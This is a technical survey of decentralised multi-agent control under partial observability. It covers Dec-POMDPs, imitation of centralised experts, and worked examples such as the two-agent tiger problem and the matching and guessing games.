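# Partial observability in decentralised multi-agent control: when local observations do not determine the best joint action

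## Agents that share a goal but see different things

Decentralised multi-agent control is the study of teams of agents, such as robots, sensors, network routers or software programs, that pursue a common objective but act on separate information. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, describe two robots that clear rubbish from an office. Some bins are so large that both robots are needed to carry them. Each robot knows its own battery level and sees the bins within range, but it doesn't know its partner's battery level or the state of bins further away. This is called partial observability because no agent sees the whole situation, and none learns what a teammate has seen unless something in the environment conveys it. The best plan for the team may then be one that its members cannot carry out, because the right action for one agent depends on a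 fact that only another knows.

A smaller task, from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), shows this almost in isolation. A speaker and a listener are on a plane with coloured landmarks, one of which is picked at random as the goal. The speaker sees the goal's colour but cannot move. The listener can move and sees where the landmarks are, but not which one is the goal. At every step the speaker sends a message, and both agents receive the same reward, which is higher the closer the listener is to the goal (*Correcting Experience Replay for Multi-Agent Communication*, 2020). In the version described in *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), the speaker has three possible messages, the listener can stand still or move left, right, up or down, and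 the reward is minus the squared distance to the goal.

If the message channel fails, what the listener sees no longer depends on which landmark is the goal, so it has to behave the same way in every case. When the landmarks are equally likely and the reward is based on squared distance, the listener does best by heading for the average of their positions, which may not be close to any of them. A controller that received both agents' observations would steer straight for the goal, because together those observations contain all the information the task requires. *Correcting Experience Replay* includes a milder variant of this failure, in which a quarter of the messages are lost.

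### The Dec-POMDP

The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment. In this example, it consists of the listener's position and velocity, the positions of the landmarks, and which landmark is the goal. A *local observation* is what one agent receives at one time step. Each agent can act only on its *history*, the sequence of its own past observations and actions. The agents act simultaneously, and their choices together form the *joint action*. With three messages and five moves, there are fifteen joint actions. A *policy* maps an agent's history to its next action, and a *decentralised policy* is a set of policies, one per agent.

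The *shared reward* is a single number for the whole team at each step. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) defines a team by this reward alone, so the agents all have the same preferences and no private goals. Other theories of teamwork also require joint commitments or mutual beliefs, which Pynadath and Tambe treat only as ways a team may earn more reward.

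The standard model that puts the parts together is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and joint action, and on nothing earlier. In notation close to that of Oliehoek and Amato, a Dec-POMDP is a tuple

$$\langle D, S, A, T, \Omega, O, R, H, b_0 \rangle$$

with these components:

- $D = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is the set of agents.
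- $S$ is a finite set of states, and $b_0$ is the probability distribution over the initial state.
- $A = A_1 \times \dots \times A_n$ is the set of joint actions $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where $A_i$ holds the actions open to agent $i$.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $\Omega = \Omega_1 \times \dots \times \Omega_n$ is the set of joint observations $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$.
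- $O(o \mid a, s')$ is the probability of joint observation $o$ after joint action $a$ has led to $s'$. Agent $i$ receives only its own entry, $o_i$.
- $R(s, a)$ is the shared reward for joint action $a$ in state $s$.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the task ends.

At each step agent $i$ looks up its history $h_i$ and plays $a_i = \pi_i(h_i)$. The joint action earns a reward and moves the state, the new state produces a joint observation, and each agent adds its own action and its own observation to its history. The objective is to find the decentralised policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ with the highest expected total reward,

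$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, b_0, \pi\right].$$

For tasks without a fixed end, authors usually drop $H$ and multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, so that the sum stays finite.

The formula has the same form as the objective of any sequential decision problem, but the maximum is taken over a smaller set of policies. Together, the agents' rules define a function from joint histories to joint actions. As Oliehoek and Amato stress, only some such functions qualify, because agent $i$ must take the same action whenever it has the same history, whatever the others have seen. For example, if two agents act once, each with two possible observations and two possible actions, a central controller can assign any of 4 joint actions to each of 4 joint observations, which gives $4^4 = 256$ rules. Each agent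 alone has $2^2 = 4$ rules, so the team has only 16, which may not include the best of the 256.

In this model, agents see neither each other's actions nor the reward. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that a reward could reveal the state, so a modeller who wants agents to see it should include it in their observations. Communication needs no addition to the model, because a message is an action by the sender that affects an observation of the receiver. Its meaning depends on the two agents' policies. Agents gain nothing by randomising, since Oliehoek and colleagues prove that at least one optimal joint policy is deterministic.

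Some texts, such as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), write the policy as a function of the latest observation alone. Amato (2024) warns in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they may do well or even be optimal in simpler classes of problem.

### Neighbouring models

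Models related to the Dec-POMDP differ from it in whether the agents' combined observations determine the state, in whether each agent sees what the others see, or in both.

| | The pooled observations fix the state | The pooled observations leave the state uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees what the others see | Multi-agent MDP | Multi-agent POMDP |
| Each agent sees only its own observations | Dec-MDP | Dec-POMDP |

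With a single agent, the second question does not apply, and the two columns become the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent sees the state, and the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which it does not. All the other entries are special cases of the Dec-POMDP.

In a multi-agent MDP every agent sees the full state, so the problem can be solved as a single MDP by treating the joint action as one large action and then giving each agent its part of the solution. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents must agree beforehand on which one to play, or each may pick its part of a different optimum. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the reduction to a single MDP keeps the optimal value but loses the information about which optimal joint action the agents will play.

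In a Dec-MDP, the agents' combined observations determine the state, even though each agent may see only part of it. Oliehoek and Amato give the example of robots that each know their own location perfectly but not the others'. The speaker and listener are in nearly the same position, since the goal's colour and the relative positions of the landmarks together determine everything that affects the reward. In both cases the sensors are noiseless and the team collectively has every relevant fact, but the agents can still do worse than a central controller, and better sensors of the same kind would not help. Oliehoek and colleagues describe the lack of a common signal in a full Dec-POMDP as an addition to state uncertainty, because agents that could share every observation instantly would still not know the state.

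Oliehoek and Amato observe that a multi-agent POMDP would have the same tuple as a Dec-POMDP, because the tuple does not specify what each agent can communicate to the others. They correct the definition by separating the environment from the agents' access to information. One can then hold the environment fixed, change only who knows what, and attribute any change in the best achievable reward to information.

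A further generalisation, the partially observable stochastic game of game theory, gives each agent its own reward. When all the rewards are identical, the game is a Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán classes these two models as the same tuple, so no theorem is needed to connect them.

### Two experts, and training with more information than execution

Two centralised controllers serve as yardsticks for a decentralised team. The *state-seeing expert* sees the true state and chooses every agent's action. It solves the multi-agent MDP underlying the task, and Oliehoek and Amato liken it to a puppeteer. The *pooled-observation expert* sees all agents' observations, but not the state, and also chooses every action. It solves the multi-agent POMDP. Because it knows the whole joint action and the whole joint observation at each step, it can compress everything so far into one belief, a probability distribution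 $b$ over states, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid a, s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

An agent in a Dec-POMDP cannot carry out this update, since it knows only its own entries of $a$ and $o$.

The best expert that sees the state earns at least as much in expectation as the best expert that sees the agents' pooled observations, which earns at least as much as the best decentralised team. This is because a better-informed controller can always ignore its extra information and act as the less informed one would. Oliehoek and colleagues prove the corresponding ordering for the values of individual actions.

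Papers do not always distinguish an expert that sees the state from one that sees the agents' pooled observations. Lin, Debord and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller*, describe a central expert "with full observability" but build it by joining all agents' observations into one vector. This is a pooled-observation expert, and it has full observability only where the pooled observations determine the state. The distinction affects how to interpret a team earning less reward than the expert. A shortfall against a state-seeing expert may come from noise that sharing observations would not remove. If a team at its own optimum earns less than the best pooled-observation expert, however, it is losing reward because the observations are divided among its agents.

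Deploying a pooled-observation expert requires fast and reliable communication at every step. When this is unavailable, the usual compromise is *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which the team learns or plans using all agents' information, and then each agent acts on its own history alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this the dominant approach in cooperative multi-agent learning, and more a design principle than an algorithm. Amato finds the idea "quite vague", knows of no formal definition and declines to offer one. He uses "centralised training" for any training that relies on information agents will lack when they act, which may include the true state, the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of future reward. In the method of Lowe and colleagues, for instance, a component called the critic scores actions during training using every agent's observations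 and actions, and the designers discard it before deployment.

Centralised training lets agents agree on conventions in advance. The speaker and listener can fix which message stands for which colour, and each can know the other's full policy. But training does not give them access to each other's observations once the task begins. If the listener's history does not depend on the goal, its actions cannot depend on the goal either, however much central information was available during training.

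### Where the model came from

Economists studied this problem before it had its present name. Marschak, in 1955, and Radner, in 1962, analysed teams whose members share a payoff and decide once, each using their own information. Later work, including a survey by Ho in 1980, extended team theory to systems that change with time. In the basic team problem, each member's observation is a fixed function of the state, and a strategy maps that one observation to a decision. Pynadath and Tambe, in an article that first appeared in 2002, extended this problem by letting the state evolve, making the observations noisy, and letting strategies depend on everything an agent had seen. Control theorists had been working with closely related models of decentralised control since the 1980s.

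Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman introduced the name Dec-POMDP in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, originally 2000). They extended the POMDP to several agents with separate observations, defined the Dec-MDP as the case in which those observations jointly determine the state, and proved that finding the best decentralised policy is much harder in the worst case than solving a single-controller MDP or POMDP. Other groups developed essentially the same model at about the same time under other names, such as Pynadath and Tambe's "multiagent team decision problem". The definition has since been stable. For example, *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) uses the same components, with a discount factor in place of the horizon.

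### The two-agent tiger problem

In the speaker-listener task, one agent has all of the missing information. More often, each agent has only part of it, and that part is unreliable. The standard small example is the decentralised tiger problem, which Nair, Tambe and colleagues adapted from an earlier single-agent puzzle in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003).

Two agents stand in a corridor with a left door and a right door. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other. The state is the tiger's position, and each position initially has probability 0.5. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door, without seeing what its partner does. They choose their first actions before either has heard anything.

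Listening gives the agents information only when both do it. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is and each agent independently hears the correct side, left or right, with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position is reset to left or right with equal probability, and both agents hear "left" or "right" at random.

The rewards below are those of Nair and colleagues, and Oliehoek and Amato print the same figures.

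| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | +20 |
| Both open right | +20 | −50 |
| One opens left, the other opens right | −100 | −100 |
| One opens left, the other listens | −101 | +9 |
| One opens right, the other listens | +9 | −101 |

Most of the entries follow from a few rewards and penalties. Each agent that listens loses 1. An agent that opens the treasure door alone earns 10, so the team gets 9 if its partner listens. An agent that opens the tiger's door alone loses 100, so the team loses 101 if its partner listens. Opening the treasure door together earns the team 20. Opening the tiger's door together loses 50, half the penalty for opening it alone, so if one agent is about to open that door by mistake, the team does better if the other opens it too. The value of opening a door therefore depends on what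 the other agent is about to do, which depends on what that agent has heard.

After both agents listen once, both have heard correctly with probability $0.85^2 = 0.7225$ and both wrongly with probability $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. In the remaining 25.5% of cases, one has heard "left" and the other "right", and neither can tell that this has happened.

Some of the rules make little sense as a story. An agent that opens the tiger's door does not notice the attack or the penalty, and play continues, so the team may win the treasure or meet the tiger several times before the horizon. An agent that listens while its partner opens a door hears a random sound and has no sign that the tiger has moved. Oliehoek and colleagues concede that ending the episode, or letting the agents see what they found, would arguably be more natural. The rules have not changed, and they keep the problem small, with two states,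 three actions per agent and two sounds per agent.

Values for variants of the game are not comparable with those for the standard version. Nair and colleagues also tried a second reward table, in which there is no penalty when both agents open the right-hand door and the tiger is behind it. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) lowers the accuracy of hearing to 0.75 and gives the agents a 75% chance of exchanging their histories when both listen.

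In the standard game, the state-seeing expert knows before every move which door hides the tiger. The pooled-observation expert hears both agents' sounds and, since it chooses both actions, always knows when the tiger has moved. Each agent hears only its own sounds and knows its own past actions and its partner's policy.

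## When local observations cannot reproduce an expert's choice

A listener that receives no messages cannot act as a central controller would have it act, and Lin and colleagues describe the general case in an appendix. They write the expert as a function $\pi^*$ from joint observations to joint actions and split it into one component per agent:

$$\pi^*(o) = (\pi_1^*(o), \dots, \pi_n^*(o)).$$

Each component takes everyone's observations as input, whereas agent $i$'s own rule $\pi_i$ takes only $o_i$. Decentralising the expert means finding rules such that $\pi_i(o_i) = \pi_i^*(o)$ for every agent and every joint observation. No such rules exist if, for some agent $i$,

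$$\pi_i^*(o_i, o_{-i}) \neq \pi_i^*(o_i, \tilde{o}_{-i}),$$

where $o_{-i}$ and $\tilde{o}_{-i}$ are two possible sets of observations for the other agents. Agent $i$ cannot tell the two cases apart, so it plays the same action in both and departs from the expert in at least one. Lin, Debord and colleagues (2019), in *CESMA*, an earlier version of the same paper, named this the "partial observability problem of decentralization".

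### Correcting the definition

Both versions of the paper then restate the condition formally, but the formal condition is too broad because it compares whole joint actions. Under it, there is a problem if two joint observations agree on $o_i$ but $\pi^*(o) \neq \pi^*(\tilde{o})$. Suppose each of two agents sees one random bit, $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the expert tells each agent to name its own bit. The joint observations $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ look the same to agent 1, but the expert's joint actions for them are different, namely $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The condition therefore holds, even though both agents can copy this expert perfectly by naming the bit they see.

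When every combination of observations is possible, the printed condition holds for any expert whose joint action ever varies. If it did not hold, changing only one agent's observation could never change the joint action, because the other agent's observation would stay the same. We can get from any combination to any other by changing one agent's observation at a time, so the expert would always choose the same joint action.

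The fault is in the formal statement, not the idea, since the discussion leading up to it and the proof of the theorem on communication both compare agent $i$'s own action. The corrected condition also compares agent $i$'s own action, but it uses histories instead of single observations, because an agent with a memory may be able to distinguish situations that give it the same current observation. A team cannot copy a deterministic expert exactly if, for some agent $i$, two joint histories contain the same $h_i$ but the expert gives agent $i$ different actions. Both histories must be possible under the expert, because a team that copies it exactly never meets any others. Agent $i$'s observations are then *insufficient* relative to that expert. If no agent has such a pair, each $h_i$ goes with exactly one action, and a table of these actions is a decentralised policy that reproduces the expert.

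The same condition appears in work on a single teacher and student. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, consider a teacher that sees more than its student and acts differently in two states that look identical to the student. They also put the condition for exact copying in terms of probability: given what the student observes, the teacher's action is independent of what the teacher observes. For a team, with $A_i$ as the action that the expert gives agent $i$, the corresponding requirement is

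$$A_i \perp h_{-i} \mid h_i \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

In words, once agent $i$'s history is known, the other agents' histories carry no further information about the action the expert would give agent $i$. For a deterministic expert that sees the pooled observations, this holds exactly when the corrected condition never arises. An expert that randomises must also meet a requirement on how its choices for different agents are related.

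### Measuring the missing information

The conditional entropy of the expert's action measures how uncertain agent $i$ remains about what the expert would have it do:

$$\mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h_i) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 P(A_i \mid h_i)\right].$$

($\mathbb{H}$ is entropy, not the horizon $H$.) It is 0 if the history always fixes the action, and 1 bit if the history always leaves two equally likely actions. The conditional mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that would disappear if agent $i$ learned everyone else's history:

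$$I(A_i; h_{-i} \mid h_i) = \mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h_i) - \mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the joint history. A deterministic pooled-observation expert has $\mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h) = 0$, so the two measures are equal. For a state-seeing expert they can differ. Suppose there is a third random bit that neither agent sees, and the expert tells agent 1 to name it. Agent 1 is missing one full bit about its action, but the mutual information is zero, because agent 2 has nothing useful to tell it. Only the mutual information isolates the shortfall that comes from dividing observations among the agents. Tessera and colleagues build diagnostics for standard test tasks from measures of this kind.

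Dobbe, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin (2017), in *Fully Decentralized Policies for Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the information an agent does have. They treat a local policy as a lossy compression of the full state. However the agent computes its action, that action cannot contain more information about the expert's choice than the agent's own measurement does. This puts a lower limit on the average error of any copy. When actions and measurements follow a joint Gaussian distribution, the limit has a simple form. If the expert's action for agent $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and correlation $\rho_i$ with what the agent measures, the smallest possible expected squared error is

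$$\sum_i \sigma_i^2 (1 - \rho_i^2).$$

As the correlation falls, the best copy responds less to its own measurement, and at zero correlation it always plays the expert's average action. The listener does much the same when it heads for the average position of the landmarks.

For a whole team, Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Master-Mind*, derive an exact expression for the smallest mismatch. They consider students that each draw an action from their own distribution $q_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, and they measure mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the notation used here, and without messages, their result is

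$$\min_{q_1,\dots,q_n} \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(P^*(A \mid h) \,\Big\|\, \prod_i q_i(A_i \mid h_i)\Big)\right] = \mathrm{TC}(A \mid h) + \sum_i I(A_i; h_{-i} \mid h_i).$$

$P^*(A \mid h)$ is the expert's distribution over joint actions. The total correlation, $\mathrm{TC}(A \mid h) = \sum_i \mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h) - \mathbb{H}(A \mid h)$, measures how much the agents' actions still depend on one another once all the histories are known.

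The proof takes three steps:

1. Because the students' joint distribution is a product, the expected divergence equals $-\mathbb{H}(A \mid h)$ plus one term per agent, $\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 q_i(A_i \mid h_i)]$.
2. Each of these terms is smallest when $q_i$ matches the frequencies with which the expert chooses each action given $h_i$, and its value is then $\mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h_i)$.
3. Replacing $\mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h_i)$ with $\mathbb{H}(A_i \mid h) + I(A_i; h_{-i} \mid h_i)$ and collecting terms gives the result.

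With a deterministic expert, the total correlation is zero, so copying can fail only because agents lack information. With a randomised expert, copying can fail even when no agent lacks any information. Vyaltsev and colleagues give the example of two agents that must swap places through a corridor wide enough for one. The expert picks at random which agent goes and which waits. Each agent goes half the time, so students that copy these frequencies and draw their actions separately will collide in a quarter of cases and both wait in another quarter. The total correlation is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. Vyaltsev and colleagues trained three existing methods of this kind on the corridor alone, and about 50% of the joint actions were valid.

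So a team can copy a randomised expert exactly only if the expert's random choices for different agents are also independent of one another given the joint history. A shared source of randomness removes this extra requirement. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2026) give all agents a common random signal. The agents use it to determine which pattern of joint behaviour to follow, without exchanging observations or actions.

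The agents in the corridor can avoid losing any reward by agreeing in advance that the one on the left goes first. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) proves more generally that for any joint policy in which the agents' choices depend on one another, there is a policy with independent choices that has the same value in every state. The theorem applies to choices made in a known state, so it does not help an agent that lacks information its teammate has.

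### The matching game and the guessing game

Two one-step games show what agents can and cannot achieve with insufficient observations. In both games, two agents each see their own bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other agent's bit. The agents then each name one bit simultaneously, without communicating.

In the *matching game*, the team earns 1 if both agents name the same bit and 0 otherwise. An expert that always has both agents name agent 1's bit, so that $\pi^*(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, x_1)$, earns 1 every time. Agent 1 can copy its part exactly, but agent 2 knows nothing about $x_1$ and is missing 1 bit of information. Whatever rule agent 2 follows, it agrees with the expert only half the time. The team can still earn 1 every time if both agents always name 0.

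In this game, 16 deterministic experts earn a reward of 1, since an expert can choose either $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$ for each of the four joint observations. A decentralised team can copy only two of them, the one that always chooses $(0,0)$ and the one that always chooses $(1,1)$. Because all 16 earn the same reward, training an expert for reward alone does not favour these two.

In the *guessing game* the team earns 1 if each agent names the other's bit, and 0 otherwise. The expert's rule, $\pi^*(x_1, x_2) = (x_2, x_1)$, again earns 1 every time. Each agent is now missing 1 bit, and this time the team loses reward. Its best expected reward is 1/2, which it earns if each agent names its own bit, because both are right whenever the bits are equal.

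No decentralised pair can win with probability above 1/2. Agent 1's answer depends only on $x_1$ and perhaps on random numbers the agents drew together beforehand. These are all independent of $x_2$, so agent 1 names $x_2$ correctly with probability exactly 1/2, and the team wins only if agent 1 is right.

When both agents name their own bits, their errors coincide, but neither agent is right more often. Of the team's 16 pairs of deterministic rules, two win half the time, the one where both agents name their own bit and the one where both name its opposite. Twelve pairs win a quarter of the time, and the remaining two never win.

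Researchers in quantum information know this game as "guess your neighbour's input", usually with $N$ players in a ring who must each name the next player's bit. Acín, Almeida and colleagues (2012), in *Guess your neighbour's input*, prove that the best winning probability is

$$\max_{x}\,[\,q(x) + q(\bar{x})\,],$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability of the string of bits $x$, and $\bar{x}$ is the same string with every bit flipped. Suppose that a deterministic strategy wins on some string $y$. Any string other than $y$ and $\bar{y}$ contains a player whose own bit is the same as in $y$ but whose neighbour's bit is different. That player gives the same answer as before and is now wrong. The strategy can therefore win on at most $y$ and $\bar{y}$. With fair, independent bits this gives $2^{1-N}$, which is 1/2 for two players and 1/512 for ten, while an expert that sees all the bits always wins.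 Acín and colleagues also show that sharing entangled quantum particles does not raise the limit. For fair bits, *Guess your neighbour's input* (2010) extends this to any correlations between the players, even ones stronger than quantum theory allows, that do not let them send signals.

The formula also applies to correlated bits. If two agents' bits are equal with probability 0.9, the team wins 90% of the time when each agent names its own bit, and each agent is missing about 0.47 bits of information. If the bits are always equal, each agent can tell the other's bit from its own, and the team can copy the expert exactly.

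The table compares the two games with a third, in which the team earns 1 if each agent names its own bit. All the bits are fair and independent. The "sampled copy" is a pair of students that each pick actions at random, as often as the expert picks them when the student sees the same observation, following the formula of Vyaltsev and colleagues.

| | Naming one's own bit | Matching game | Guessing game |
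|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's joint action | $(x_1, x_2)$ | $(x_1, x_1)$ | $(x_2, x_1)$ |
| Bits missing to agents 1 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Expert's expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sampled copy's expected reward | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Best decentralised expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

Not seeing the full state, being unable to copy an expert and being unable to match its reward are three different limitations. In all three games, the state consists of both bits, and neither agent sees both. When each agent names its own bit, the team can still copy an expert and match its reward. In the matching game, the team cannot copy one particular expert but can still earn as much as that expert. In the guessing game, it can do neither.

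The *value gap* is the best expected reward of a centralised expert minus that of the best decentralised policy. It is 0 in the matching game and 1/2 in the guessing game. The *imitation gap*, as defined in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020), is the mismatch between an expert's policy and that of a student trained to copy it from less information. This definition does not refer to reward. The paper proves that a student trained on the usual imitation objective learns the average of the expert's policies over all the situations the student cannot tell apart. In these games, that student is the sampled copy.

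Some researchers aim to reproduce a given controller. *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (2019) defines the "decentralization problem" as finding local rules and messages whose combined output equals that of a given central policy, and does not optimise the team's objective directly. Dobbe and colleagues also measure distance from the central solution, but they acknowledge that the best decentralised policy may be very different from that solution. They suggest measuring lost reward instead and leave that to future work.

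No measure that depends only on observations and expert actions can determine the value gap. Suppose the matching game used a stricter rule, paying 1 only if both agents named agent 1's bit. The same expert would still earn 1, with the same actions and the same missing bit, but agent 2 would now have to guess $x_1$, so the best decentralised pair would earn 1/2. The value gap therefore differs between the two rules, even though the observations and expert actions are the same.

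Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, study this situation for a single learner that never sees the reward. They call an expert imitable if the learner can compute, from the recorded behaviour, a policy that matches the expert's reward in every environment consistent with a given causal diagram. In their example, drones film cars on a highway but cannot see the tail light of the car ahead, which each driver reacts to. In a version with binary variables, a learner can exactly match how often the drivers take each action, given what the drones record, and still earn 0.5 where the drivers earn 1. But if the tail light affects the reward only through the driver's action, matching these frequencies earns the drivers' expected reward, even though the learner cannot predict each individual action.

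### What the mismatch cost limits

Lin and colleagues relate mismatch to reward through a theorem that they carry over from single-agent imitation learning. It applies to students that train over $N$ rounds, in a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. After enough rounds, at least one of the decentralised policies $\hat{\pi}$ produced along the way satisfies

$$V(\hat{\pi}) \geq V(\pi^*) - u H \mu_N - O(1).$$

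Here $u$ is an upper limit on the total reward lost by departing from the expert for one step and following it afterwards. The term $\mu_N$ is the average mismatch of the best single decentralised policy over the situations the students met in training. The $O(1)$ term does not grow with $H$.

If the observations are insufficient, $\mu_N$ may be unable to fall to zero. Lin and colleagues express this as a lower bound, $\mu_N \geq C_p$, and give the best available guarantee as $V(\pi^*) - H C_p - O(1)$. They omit the factor $u$, which makes no difference when $u = 1$.

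Because $\mu_N$ is at least $C_p$, the reward that the theorem guarantees is at most $V(\pi^*) - u H C_p$. The team could still earn more than this, because the theorem only bounds the reward from below. But it isn't certain to earn even this much, since $\mu_N$ may be larger than $C_p$.

The agents play the matching game $H$ times with fresh bits, and a mismatch is counted whenever their joint action differs from the expert's. Agent 2 can name agent 1's bit correctly only half the time, so $C_p = 1/2$. One mismatch loses at most 1 unit of reward, so $u = 1$, and the theorem can guarantee no more than about $H/2$. A team that always names 0 differs from the expert in half the rounds on average and still earns $H$. If agent 1 names its own bit while agent 2 always names 0, the team has the same average number of mismatches but earns only $H/2$ on average. In the repeated guessing game $C_p$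 is also 1/2, and the best possible team earns $H/2$. The best team therefore loses half the reward in the guessing game and none in the matching game, although the mismatch cost is the same in both.

The 2019 version of the paper makes a stronger claim, that decentralising a policy under these assumptions "always requires paying a cost of partial observability", although it adds that the cost was sometimes negligible in the experiments. The matching game is a counterexample if "cost" means lost reward. The 2021 version drops the claim and describes $\mu_N$ as a guarantee on the reward the agents can obtain. In one of its experiments, the students earned more reward than their expert, which could move only one agent at a time.

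Mammadov and colleagues quote another bound that works in only one direction. If the mismatch between teacher and student is at most $\varepsilon$, and no single reward is larger in size than $R_{\max}$, the student loses at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

in discounted reward. A small mismatch therefore guarantees a small loss, but a large mismatch does not imply a large one. The guarantee is also weak over long horizons. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, no two policies can differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, and the bound is below that figure only if $\varepsilon$ is less than 0.00005.

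## How much reward is lost, and from which source

A count of how often a team departs from an expert cannot show how much reward the team has to give up. That requires comparing the best each kind of controller can do. Let $V_{\text{state}}$ be the expected total reward of the best state-seeing expert, $V_{\text{pool}}$ that of the best pooled-observation expert, and $V_{\text{dec}}$ that of the best decentralised policy. The value gap between the state-seeing expert and the team has two parts:

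$$V_{\text{state}} - V_{\text{dec}} = (V_{\text{state}} - V_{\text{pool}}) + (V_{\text{pool}} - V_{\text{dec}}).$$

The first part of the loss comes from information the team would lack even if the agents shared every observation. The second part comes from information the team has but that is split among the agents. In a Dec-MDP the pooled observations determine the state, so the first part is zero. The guessing game is a Dec-MDP, so its whole gap of 1/2 belongs to the second part. In a multi-agent POMDP every agent sees what the others see, so the second part is zero.

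### Why neither part can be negative

A single argument covers both parts. It uses a formulation from Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\**. Start with rules that may choose each agent's action from everything that has happened, including all past states and all agents' observations. Then restrict them:

- The state-seeing expert needs no restriction. Rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and joint action, so a controller that sees the state gains nothing from the observations as well.
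- The pooled-observation expert must choose the same joint action whenever the joint history $h$ is the same, whatever the states were.
- A decentralised team must give agent $i$ the same action whenever $h_i$ is the same, whatever the states were and whatever the others observed.

If two joint histories are the same, then each agent's own history is the same in both. Any rule that meets the decentralised restriction therefore also meets the pooled one. The three sets of rules are nested, and the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller, so

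$$V_{\text{state}} \geq V_{\text{pool}} \geq V_{\text{dec}}.$$

Koops and colleagues use the same reasoning to compute upper limits on $V_{\text{dec}}$: removing any of the restrictions can only raise the maximum.

Oliehoek and colleagues study intermediate cases, in which agents learn each other's observations after a delay. They prove that a longer delay never raises the best value. With no delay, the team is equivalent to the pooled-observation expert, and with a delay longer than the task, it is an ordinary decentralised team.

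In team theory, the second part of the gap is a value of information. Marschak and Radner compared *information structures*, which specify what each team member observes, by the best expected payoff the team can achieve under each. The difference $V_{\text{pool}} - V_{\text{dec}}$ is how much this payoff rises when members share all their observations, before subtracting any cost of sharing, so it is the most a team should pay for a system that shares everything.

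This value belongs to the information structure as a whole and cannot always be divided into a contribution from each agent. In the guessing game, telling only agent 1 both bits is worth nothing, because agent 2 still has to guess agent 1's bit and the team still wins half the time. The same is true of telling only agent 2, but telling both agents is worth 1/2.

### Two steps of the tiger problem

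The tiger problem has both kinds of loss, and the two-step version is simple enough to calculate them by hand. The expert, which sees the state, has both agents open the treasure door at each step and earns $20 + 20 = 40$.

The pooled-observation expert starts with no information. If it had both agents open the same door at once, it would earn 20 or −50 with equal probability, an average of −15. It would also know no more at the second step. It does better to have both agents listen, which costs 2. At the second step there are three cases:

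| What the agents heard | Probability | Expert's joint action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both heard the correct side | 0.7225 | Both open the treasure door | +20 |
| Both heard the wrong side | 0.0225 | Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They heard different sides | 0.255 | Both listen | −2 |

The expert can't tell the first two cases apart, but it knows when the sounds agree, which happens with probability 0.745. The tiger is then on the side they indicate with probability $0.7225/0.745 \approx 0.97$, so opening the other door is a good bet. When the sounds differ they cancel out, the belief returns to 0.5, and listening again is the cheapest action. The expected total is

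$$-2 + 0.7225(20) + 0.0225(-50) + 0.255(-2) = 10.815.$$

Now suppose that a decentralised team tries to do the same. Both agents listen, and then each opens the door opposite the sound it heard. The agents still open the same door when their sounds agree, but when the sounds differ they open different doors, which costs 100:

$$-2 + 0.7225(20) + 0.0225(-50) + 0.255(-100) = -14.175.$$

Only the last term has changed. When the sounds differ, the expert loses only 2 because it knows that they differ, but the agents lose 100 because neither of them knows.

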